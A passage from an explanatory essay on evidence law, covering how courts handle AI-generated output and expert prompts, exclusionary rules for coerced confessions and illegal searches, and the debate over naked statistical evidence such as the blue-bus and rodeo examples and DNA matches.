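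The Toronto Lawyers' Association doubted that new rules were needed, since courts can interpret the existing ones to cover AI. By mid-November 2026 the proposal was with the province's Attorney General, and a member of the subcommittee that worked on it expected the final text soon.

Prompts can reveal a lot about a method. In a lawsuit over a deadly explosion in Houston, an engineer 3M had hired as an expert turned over about 350 pages of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), he had asked it to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". That request fits Yudkowsky's description of a clever arguer, who writes the conclusion before the reasons. The jury assigned 3M 30 per cent of the fault, though we can't tell how much the conversations influenced its decision.

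In another case, a federal magistrate judge ordered a party to hand over the prompts that its expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used, because they were part of her method. The order was on hold in early December 2026 while a district judge reviewed it.

### Is testing enough without an explanation?

Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, so courts have to decide whether good test results are enough. The committee's draft guidance on Rule 707 says that judges should usually exclude the output of a process that nobody can explain. But the party offering the output may overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

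In an article that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that an explanation is essential. They read Daubert as requiring judges to examine the method that produces a result, which they think is impossible if the system only reports a match. One of their examples is a program that learned to identify horses in photographs. It seemed to work, but it was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Tests on more pictures from the same collection would not have revealed the problem.

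Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney reply that independent testing can justify trust without a full explanation, and that testing and error rates are Daubert factors. They borrow an example from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Given a choice between a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe and one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no such explanation, most people would fly in the second. But Feigenson and Carney say that nobody seems to have tested generative AI models well enough to satisfy Daubert.

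A hundred safe flights are reassuring but don't prove that an aircraft is very safe. An aircraft that crashes on average once in 100 flights still has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 flights safely. Similarly, a program that makes no false matches in 300 tests could still have a false-match rate of about 1 per cent.

The error rate also has to apply to the way people use the program. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. That may be good enough for checking one traveller against one passport. But if the police compare one photo with a database of 500,000 faces, the program will produce about 50 false matches. The St Louis police arrested and jailed a man named Gatlin largely because of a wrong match, and he is suing them for failing to train their officers.

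An expert can explain an untested method accurately without showing that its answer is likely to be right. The patent expert also used a second program, which he did understand. It combined several factors, such as the number of inventors named on a patent, and he gave them equal weight. The court excluded this analysis too, because he had no reason to think that the factors, weighted this way, measured a patent's value.

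Testing is therefore the better evidence of how often a method is right, if the tests resemble the case. An explanation helps a judge decide whether they do. Anyone who knew that the horse program relied on a copyright tag would have known to test it on pictures without one. Without an explanation, the party offering the output needs to test the system under more conditions, and people who don't sell it should run the tests.

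Good general results don't show that a device worked properly in a particular case. The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that an accurate device can still fail, for instance because nobody calibrated it or updated its software. A judge can detect such a failure only from records of how someone used the device in that case, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

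## Why do courts turn away some evidence that is probably true?

Courts exclude some evidence because the police obtained it illegally, even when it is probably true. They are also reluctant to hold anyone responsible on statistics alone, even when nobody disputes the numbers. *Daubert* keeps out evidence that may be unreliable, so it doesn't explain either practice.

### Forced confessions

In January 1954, police in New Haven, Connecticut, questioned a man named Rogers about a fatal shooting in a liquor store. They had arrested him three weeks earlier with a revolver that ballistic tests later linked to the shooting. Rogers denied the shooting for six hours. An assistant police chief then pretended to phone officers, where Rogers could hear, and tell them to be ready to bring in his wife. An hour later he said he was about to send for her, and Rogers confessed. Rogers testified that his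 wife had arthritis and that he had wanted to spare her.

The trial judge let the jury hear the confession because he thought the trick was unlikely to produce a false one. This is debatable, since an innocent husband might also want to protect his wife. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rogers v. Richmond* (1961) that the judge should instead have asked whether the police had overcome Rogers's will to resist, "with complete disregard of whether or not petitioner in fact spoke the truth". The Court overturned the conviction but allowed Connecticut to try Rogers again.

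In *Rogers v. Richmond*, 365 U.S. 534 (1961), Justice Frankfurter accepted that forced confessions are sometimes false, but said the rule against them doesn't rest on this. The state has to prove its case with evidence it obtained freely and independently, and may not force the accused to supply the proof. The Supreme Court had often overturned convictions even though other evidence left little doubt that the confession was true. According to Levy (1986), *Rogers* was the first case in which the Court rejected trustworthiness as part of the test.

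Three years later, in *Jackson v. Denno*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a conviction based even partly on a coerced confession is unconstitutional, however much other evidence supports it. The Court softened this rule in 1991, when it held that a conviction can survive if the state proves beyond reasonable doubt that the confession made no difference to the verdict.

Suppose a forced confession leads the police to a hidden gun with the suspect's fingerprints on it. The gun may show that the confession is true, much as multiplication showed that Cole's factors were right. But whether the state may use the confession still depends on how the police got it.

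### Evidence from torture

The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture bars courts from using statements produced by torture as evidence, except in a case against the alleged torturer, where the statement can help prove that the torture took place.

In 2005 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided whether a tribunal hearing cases against terrorism suspects could consider statements that foreign officials might have obtained by torture, without any British involvement. The government argued that it could, but all seven judges said that it could not. The need to discipline British police can't explain this decision, since no British officer had done anything wrong. Lord Bingham described torture evidence as unreliable and unfair, but also as offensive to ordinary standards of humanity.

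The judges disagreed about what to do when nobody can be sure how officials obtained a statement. Four of them would exclude it only if torture was more likely than not, while three would exclude it if there was a real risk of torture. The majority's rule is hard on suspects, who can rarely find out what happened in a foreign prison. The judges accepted that the police could act on such a statement to prevent an attack, for example by searching a building for a bomb, even if no court could use it to convict the person who planted it.

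### Illegal searches

A forced confession may be false because of the force, but an illegal search usually doesn't make physical evidence less reliable. A bag of heroin is heroin whether or not the police had a warrant, so courts need a reason other than unreliability to exclude it.

In 1957, Cleveland police looking for a man wanted over a bombing forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home. They waved a piece of paper they said was a warrant, but nobody ever produced one in court. They found books and pictures that Ohio law treated as obscene, and a court convicted Mapp of possessing them. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court held that state courts must exclude evidence from unconstitutional searches, as federal courts had done since 1914.

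The Court gave two main reasons for excluding illegally obtained evidence. One was deterrence, since the police have less to gain from an illegal search if prosecutors can't use what it turns up. The other was the integrity of the courts, which would be helping the government benefit from breaking its own laws if they admitted the evidence. These reasons conflict when an officer honestly and reasonably relies on a warrant that a judge should not have issued. Excluding the evidence would do little to deter the officer, but admitting it would still let the government benefit from an illegal search. The Court allowed such evidence in *United States v. Leon* (1984), which shows that deterrence had become its main reason for exclusion.

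The standard objection to the exclusionary rule is that it lets guilty people go free. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, complained in 1926 that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered". In *Leon*, the Supreme Court cited estimates that the rule prevented prosecution or conviction in between 0.6 and 2.35 per cent of felony arrests. For drug arrests, which depend more on physical evidence, the estimate was 2.8 to 7.1 per cent. The rule also does nothing directly for innocent people, because a search that finds nothing produces no evidence to exclude.

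Defenders of the exclusionary rule reply that the guilty person would also have gone free if the police had obeyed the law, since they would never have found the evidence. On this view, guilty people go free because of the limits on searches, not because of the rule that enforces them. This is a good reply when no lawful search would have found the evidence. But when one would have, excluding the evidence loses a conviction that lawful police work would have secured.

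### How far does the taint spread?

The rule also covers evidence obtained indirectly through an illegal search. In 1959, federal agents in San Francisco broke into James Wah Toy's home behind his laundry and arrested him without probable cause. Toy directed them to Johnny Yee, who handed over heroin. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use Toy's statement or the heroin against Toy, because the agents had obtained both by exploiting the illegal entry.

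The agents had also arrested another man, Wong Sun, without good enough grounds. Several days after his release, he returned voluntarily and made a statement. The Court held that prosecutors could use this statement because its connection with the illegal arrest had become too weak to justify excluding it. They could also use Yee's heroin against Wong Sun, though not against the other defendant, because the agents had not invaded Wong Sun's privacy to get it.

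### Independent sources

In April 1983, federal agents watched two men, Murray and Carter, drive vehicles into and out of a Boston warehouse. The agents later lawfully seized the vehicles and found marijuana in them. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw many burlap-wrapped bales, and left without touching them. They applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. When the warrant arrived, about eight hours after the first entry, they went back in and seized 270 bales.

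In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors could use the bales if the second search was "genuinely independent" of the first. Excluding evidence that the police would have had anyway would leave them worse off than if they had obeyed the law, and the Court wanted to leave them in the same position. The result depends on how the agents came to get the warrant:

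| How the agents got the warrant | Can prosecutors use the bales? |
|---|---|
| They would have applied for it without the illegal entry, and got it without using anything they saw | Yes |
| They applied because they had seen the bales | No |
| They told the magistrate about the bales, and this affected the decision | No |

The bales and the second search are the same in all three cases. The Court's question was much like asking whether the second neighbour read the number plate off the car or copied it from the first. A lower court had not explicitly found that the agents would have applied for the warrant without the illegal entry, so the Supreme Court sent the case back for a finding on that point.

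Murray and Carter argued that this would encourage the police to break in first. If a building was empty, the police would avoid the trouble of getting a warrant, and if it wasn't, they could apply for one without mentioning the entry. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that an officer who already had grounds for a warrant would be foolish to risk losing all the evidence by entering first, and that an officer without grounds could not use anything seen inside to get a warrant.

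Scalia's answer depends on judges usually being able to tell why an officer applied for a warrant. Suppose the police illegally enter 100 warehouses, find drugs in 30 and apply for warrants only for those 30. Each application may look like one from officers who would have applied without entering first, and no judge hears about the other 70 entries. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented, wanted the police to point to a fact that a court could verify, such as having applied for the warrant before they went in. The majority thought that trial judges could reject implausible assurances from the police.

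### Inevitable discovery

On Christmas Eve 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa. Robert Williams surrendered to police in Davenport, and officers promised his lawyer that they would not question him on the drive back to Des Moines. On the way, a detective told Williams that snow might soon hide the girl's body and that her parents deserved to give her a Christian burial. Williams led the officers to the body. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in 1977 because the detective had violated his right to a lawyer.

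At a second trial, prosecutors did not mention Williams's statements or that he had led the police to the body. But they used the body as evidence, on the ground that a search party would have found it anyway. Christopher Smith's *Exclusionary Rule* (2022) describes a search by 200 volunteers, which began 21 miles east of the town of Grinnell and moved west on both sides of a highway. The organisers had told the volunteers to check every road, ditch, culvert and abandoned farm building. The search stopped when Williams agreed to help, with the nearest team about two and a half miles from the body.

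The body lay beside a culvert under a road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Reversal*, snow covered much of the body, but the girl's face and part of her brightly coloured shirt were in plain view. The cold would have kept the body in much the same condition until the volunteers arrived. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that the volunteers would have found the body, and held that this was enough to make the evidence admissible.

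The warehouse agents carried out a lawful search, but the volunteers never completed theirs. The Court therefore treated a search that would have found the body as if it had found it. This reasoning covers only evidence that the lawful search would also have produced. The volunteers would have found the body, but they would not have learned from it that Williams knew where it was. His knowledge, which is much stronger evidence that he was the killer, was not used at the second trial.

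The Court reasoned that the detective's speech should leave the prosecution no better and no worse off. This reason is better than the one the U.S. Department of Justice gave, because it holds even if the speech led to the body. The Department argued that if the police would have found something anyway, their misconduct didn't really cause the discovery. That is hard to accept, because if someone steals a car an hour before a flood would have destroyed it, the theft still caused the owner to lose it.

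Nobody can observe how an unfinished search would have ended, so the standard of proof matters a great deal. The majority required prosecutors to show only that lawful discovery was more likely than not. Justices William Brennan and Marshall accepted the exception but wanted "clear and convincing evidence". Suppose the police had a 60 per cent chance of finding the evidence lawfully in each of 100 cases. The majority's rule admits the evidence in all 100, which gives prosecutors evidence they would never otherwise have had in about 40. The dissenters' rule would probably exclude it in all 100, including the roughly 60 in which the police would have found it lawfully.

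The lawful route to the evidence can also be much more hypothetical than a search already under way. In *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, Farb describes a case in which officers illegally searched a home, found a pawn shop's receipt for a pistol and used it to find the shop's copy. The judge admitted the copy because officers in firearms cases routinely check records that would have led them to the shop. If judges accept such arguments too easily, police can break the rules and later cite a routine they never followed.

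In 2010, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the trial of Magnus Gäfgen, who had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy in Germany. A police officer had threatened Gäfgen with severe pain to make him say where he had hidden the boy. Gäfgen told him, but the boy was already dead. The trial court excluded what Gäfgen had told the police but admitted the body as evidence. Gäfgen then confessed again in court, after the judges had told him they would not use his earlier statements. The European Court ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment but that the trial was fair, because the conviction rested on the new confession.

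### Gatecrashers

Courts sometimes reject evidence even when it was properly obtained. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). There are 1,000 spectators at a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets and kept no record of who paid, so they sue one spectator at random for the price of admission. The chance that this spectator did not pay is 501 in 1,000. In a civil case the person suing usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so it seems the organisers should win.

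But the organisers could then win against all 1,000 spectators by the same argument. If admission cost £10, they would collect £10,000 on top of the £4,990 already paid, although the gatecrashers owe only £5,010. Finding for the organisers every time would be wrong in 499 cases, while finding against them every time would be wrong in 501. Their argument would therefore reduce the number of mistakes by only two, while making every honest spectator pay twice.

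Evidence can seem insufficient for a conviction even when it makes guilt very probable. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) describes two men who independently shoot at a third, Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. A single pellet kills Summers, and there is a 95 per cent chance that it came from Tice's gun. In a survey Thomson mentions, more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95 per cent or less. Even so, most people would feel uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder on this evidence, though both men are clearly guilty of attempted murder.

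### The blue bus

In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car into a parked vehicle on a Massachusetts street. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company had a franchise to run buses along that street. The court rejected her claim because it thought the evidence showed only that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim. Lawyers and philosophers now usually discuss a simplified, hypothetical version in which one company, Blue, runs 80 per cent of the buses and another runs the rest.

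In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested how people respond to such evidence. As Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, explains, the participants read that a bus had killed a dog belonging to a Mrs Prob, who was colour-blind. Only the Blue and Grey companies used the road. Different groups read different evidence, and each version made it 80 per cent likely that a Blue bus was responsible. By Bayes' rule, three of the versions work out as follows, if the companies are equally likely to be responsible at the start except where the traffic figures favour Blue:

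| Evidence | Odds on Blue before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue accounts for 80% of the traffic | 4 to 1 | 1 | 80% |
| The tyre tracks match 8 of 10 Blue buses and 2 of 10 Grey ones | 1 to 1 | 4 | 80% |
| An attendant who is right 80% of the time recorded a blue bus nearby | 1 to 1 | 4 | 80% |

The attendant worked at a weighing station ten minutes' drive away and had logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. People gave much the same probability that a Blue company bus was involved whichever evidence they read, but they were far more likely to hold the company liable on the attendant's record than on the statistics. With statistics alone, most found it not liable, even though they thought its bus was probably involved.

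People may trust a witness more than a number. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé tested this in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (1999) by having a computer program conclude that a Blue bus was responsible. According to Tripp, participants accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. The researchers found slightly more support for the idea that people acquit when they can easily imagine another culprit, but it explained only part of the difference.

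### What is missing from the statistics?

Thomson argues that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If the Red Cab company had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain the accident. But the number of red cabs in town neither explains the accident nor results from it.

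On Thomson's account, statistics can therefore be evidence about a particular case, as testimony can. If a firm refuses to hire a man, and statistics show that it employs far fewer people of his race than live nearby, Thomson would count those statistics as evidence about the man's case, because an intention to discriminate could explain both facts.

Thomson compares a verdict to a claim to know something. Bert has five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, so his friend Alfred can be 95 per cent sure that Bert will lose. But Alfred would be wrong to say "I know you'll lose" and advise Bert to throw his tickets away, even if Bert then loses. Telling someone that you know invites them to rely on more than good odds, and the more they could lose, the surer you have to be. A jury that finds someone guilty does something just as serious, and she thinks it needs evidence that would make a correct verdict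 more than luck.

This explains why people hesitate, but whether it protects defendants is less clear. Eyewitnesses are often wrong, as Thomson accepts, and a company that pays because of a mistaken witness is no better off than one that pays because of its share of the traffic.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim had been false. The attendant's record is sensitive because he would probably have written "grey bus" if a grey one had passed. The traffic figures are not sensitive, because the Blue company would still run 80 per cent of the buses if a Grey bus had killed the dog.

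They argued that sensitivity matters to the law mainly because it affects how people behave. Suppose admission to the rodeo costs £10 and a court orders any spectator it finds liable to pay £20. If the court relies on the overall numbers and finds everyone liable, an honest spectator spends £30 and a gatecrasher only £20, so there is no reason to pay at the gate. If the court relies instead on an attendant who is right 80 per cent of the time, the honest spectator spends £14 on average and the gatecrasher £16, so people have a reason to pay even though the attendant makes mistakes.

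The same argument applies to bus companies. If courts decided liability by traffic share, the Blue company would pay for every accident with an unidentified bus and the Grey company would pay for none, so Grey would have less reason to drive carefully.

A different kind of judgment can partly avoid this. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California ruled on a case about DES, a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. Many daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from each maker in proportion to its market share. In the bus case, Blue would pay 80 per cent of each loss and Grey 20 per cent. But all the DES makers had sold a harmful drug, whereas one of the bus companies had no part in the accident.

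Sensitivity doesn't fully explain Wells's results. If a Grey bus had killed the dog, its tracks would probably have matched fewer Blue buses, because eight of the ten Grey buses had a different tread. The tyre tracks are therefore as sensitive as the attendant's record, yet people were still reluctant to rely on them. Sensitivity can also depend on facts unrelated to the quality of the evidence. Suppose a camera films a burglar whose enemy had planned to fake the same film if he stayed at home. The film would have existed whether or not he was guilty, but it is still a genuine recording of him committing the crime.

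The philosopher Martin Smith suggests that evidence gives a claim the right kind of support if the claim's being false despite the evidence would need a special explanation. If the attendant logged a blue bus but the bus was grey, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or carelessness. If Blue runs 80 per cent of the buses and a Grey one hits the dog, nothing needs explaining, because one bus in five is Grey. Wells explained his results in a similar way. He thought evidence influences a verdict only if someone who believed the opposite would have to reject the evidence.

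Smith's condition can lead to more mistakes. Suppose only one of the 1,000 spectators paid. Each spectator is then 99.9 per cent likely to be a gatecrasher, but if a particular spectator had paid, that would still need no special explanation. A court that followed Smith's condition would have to let 999 gatecrashers off, although it could find someone liable based on the testimony of a witness who is wrong one time in five. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) takes the opposite view, that statistics alone should be enough to decide a civil case or even to convict someone of a crime.

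The right answer may differ between civil and criminal cases. Ross thinks criminal proof has a different justification from civil proof and that courts should interpret criminal standards especially strictly.

### DNA matches

DNA evidence is a hard case because courts accept it even though its strength comes from statistics. In the 1990s an English jury convicted Denis Adams of rape because his DNA matched a sample from the attacker. The victim had not picked him out at an identity parade and said he didn't look like the man. Adams's girlfriend said he had been with her. The prosecution put the chance that an unrelated man would match at 1 in 200 million, while the defence said it might be as high as 1 in 2 million. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because of how the jury had been told to use Bayes' rule, but a second jury also convicted him.

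Suppose that 200,000 men could have committed the crime and there is no other evidence. With the prosecution's figure, we would expect 0.001 innocent men among them to match, so a man who matches is about 99.9 per cent likely to be the source. With the defence's figure, we would expect 0.1 innocent matches, so he is about 91 per cent likely to be the source. A spectator at the rodeo where only one person paid is also 99.9 per cent likely to have got in without paying, but many people would convict the man who matches and not the spectator.

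Sensitivity explains the difference well. If Adams had not been the source, his DNA would almost certainly not have matched, whereas there would still have been 998 gatecrashers if the spectator had paid. The causal account also fits, because the attacker's leaving the sample would explain the match. Smith's account fits less well, because two strangers having the same profile would be a coincidence, like winning a lottery, and may not need special explanation.

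But sensitivity isn't enough unless guilt is also highly probable. As with face recognition, a search through millions of DNA profiles can produce several matches by chance. Each person almost certainly wouldn't have matched if their DNA had been different, but all of them may be innocent.

### What can someone outside a court use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of evidence in his 2007 essay "Scientific Evidence, Legal Evidence, Rational Evidence". Rational evidence is anything that ought to change what you believe. Legal evidence must also meet a court's rules, and scientific evidence must be open to public checking. In his example, a friend who is the police commissioner tells you in confidence that a certain man runs organised crime in your city. You would be foolish to insult the man, but a court should not imprison him on the commissioner's word, because a commissioner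 with that power could imprison anyone. A scientist also could not publish the claim as a finding, because other people cannot test it.

Rules meant to deter police misconduct therefore don't determine what anyone else should believe. Someone who reads about the 270 bales can conclude that there was marijuana in the warehouse, whatever the court decides about the warrant. Forced confessions call for more caution because pressure can produce false ones. But if a confession leads to a body whose location only the killer could have known, the reader has good reason to believe it.

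A court also has to justify its decision publicly to the person who loses. In an example from the law professor Charles Nesson, 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides, and nobody can tell which one hid. A court that convicted one of them on this evidence would openly accept a 4 per cent chance that he was innocent. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers the view that courts should not convict when they openly acknowledge such uncertainty. He doubts that the open acknowledgement makes a strong moral difference, because a conviction based on an eyewitness may carry an equally large risk of error that nobody has calculated.

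People who only need a forecast don't have to justify a judgment against anyone. The rodeo's organisers can use the number of gatecrashers to decide how many staff to put on the gate next year, and an insurer can use the traffic figures to estimate how many claims the Blue company will face.

But private decisions can also reward misconduct or treat people unfairly. A newspaper that pays for stolen documents gives thieves a reason to steal more, even if every document is genuine. A manager who learns that 501 of a firm's 1,000 employees have cheated on their expenses can reasonably check future claims more carefully. Dismissing all 1,000 would be unfair to the 499 honest ones, even though any given employee has probably cheated.
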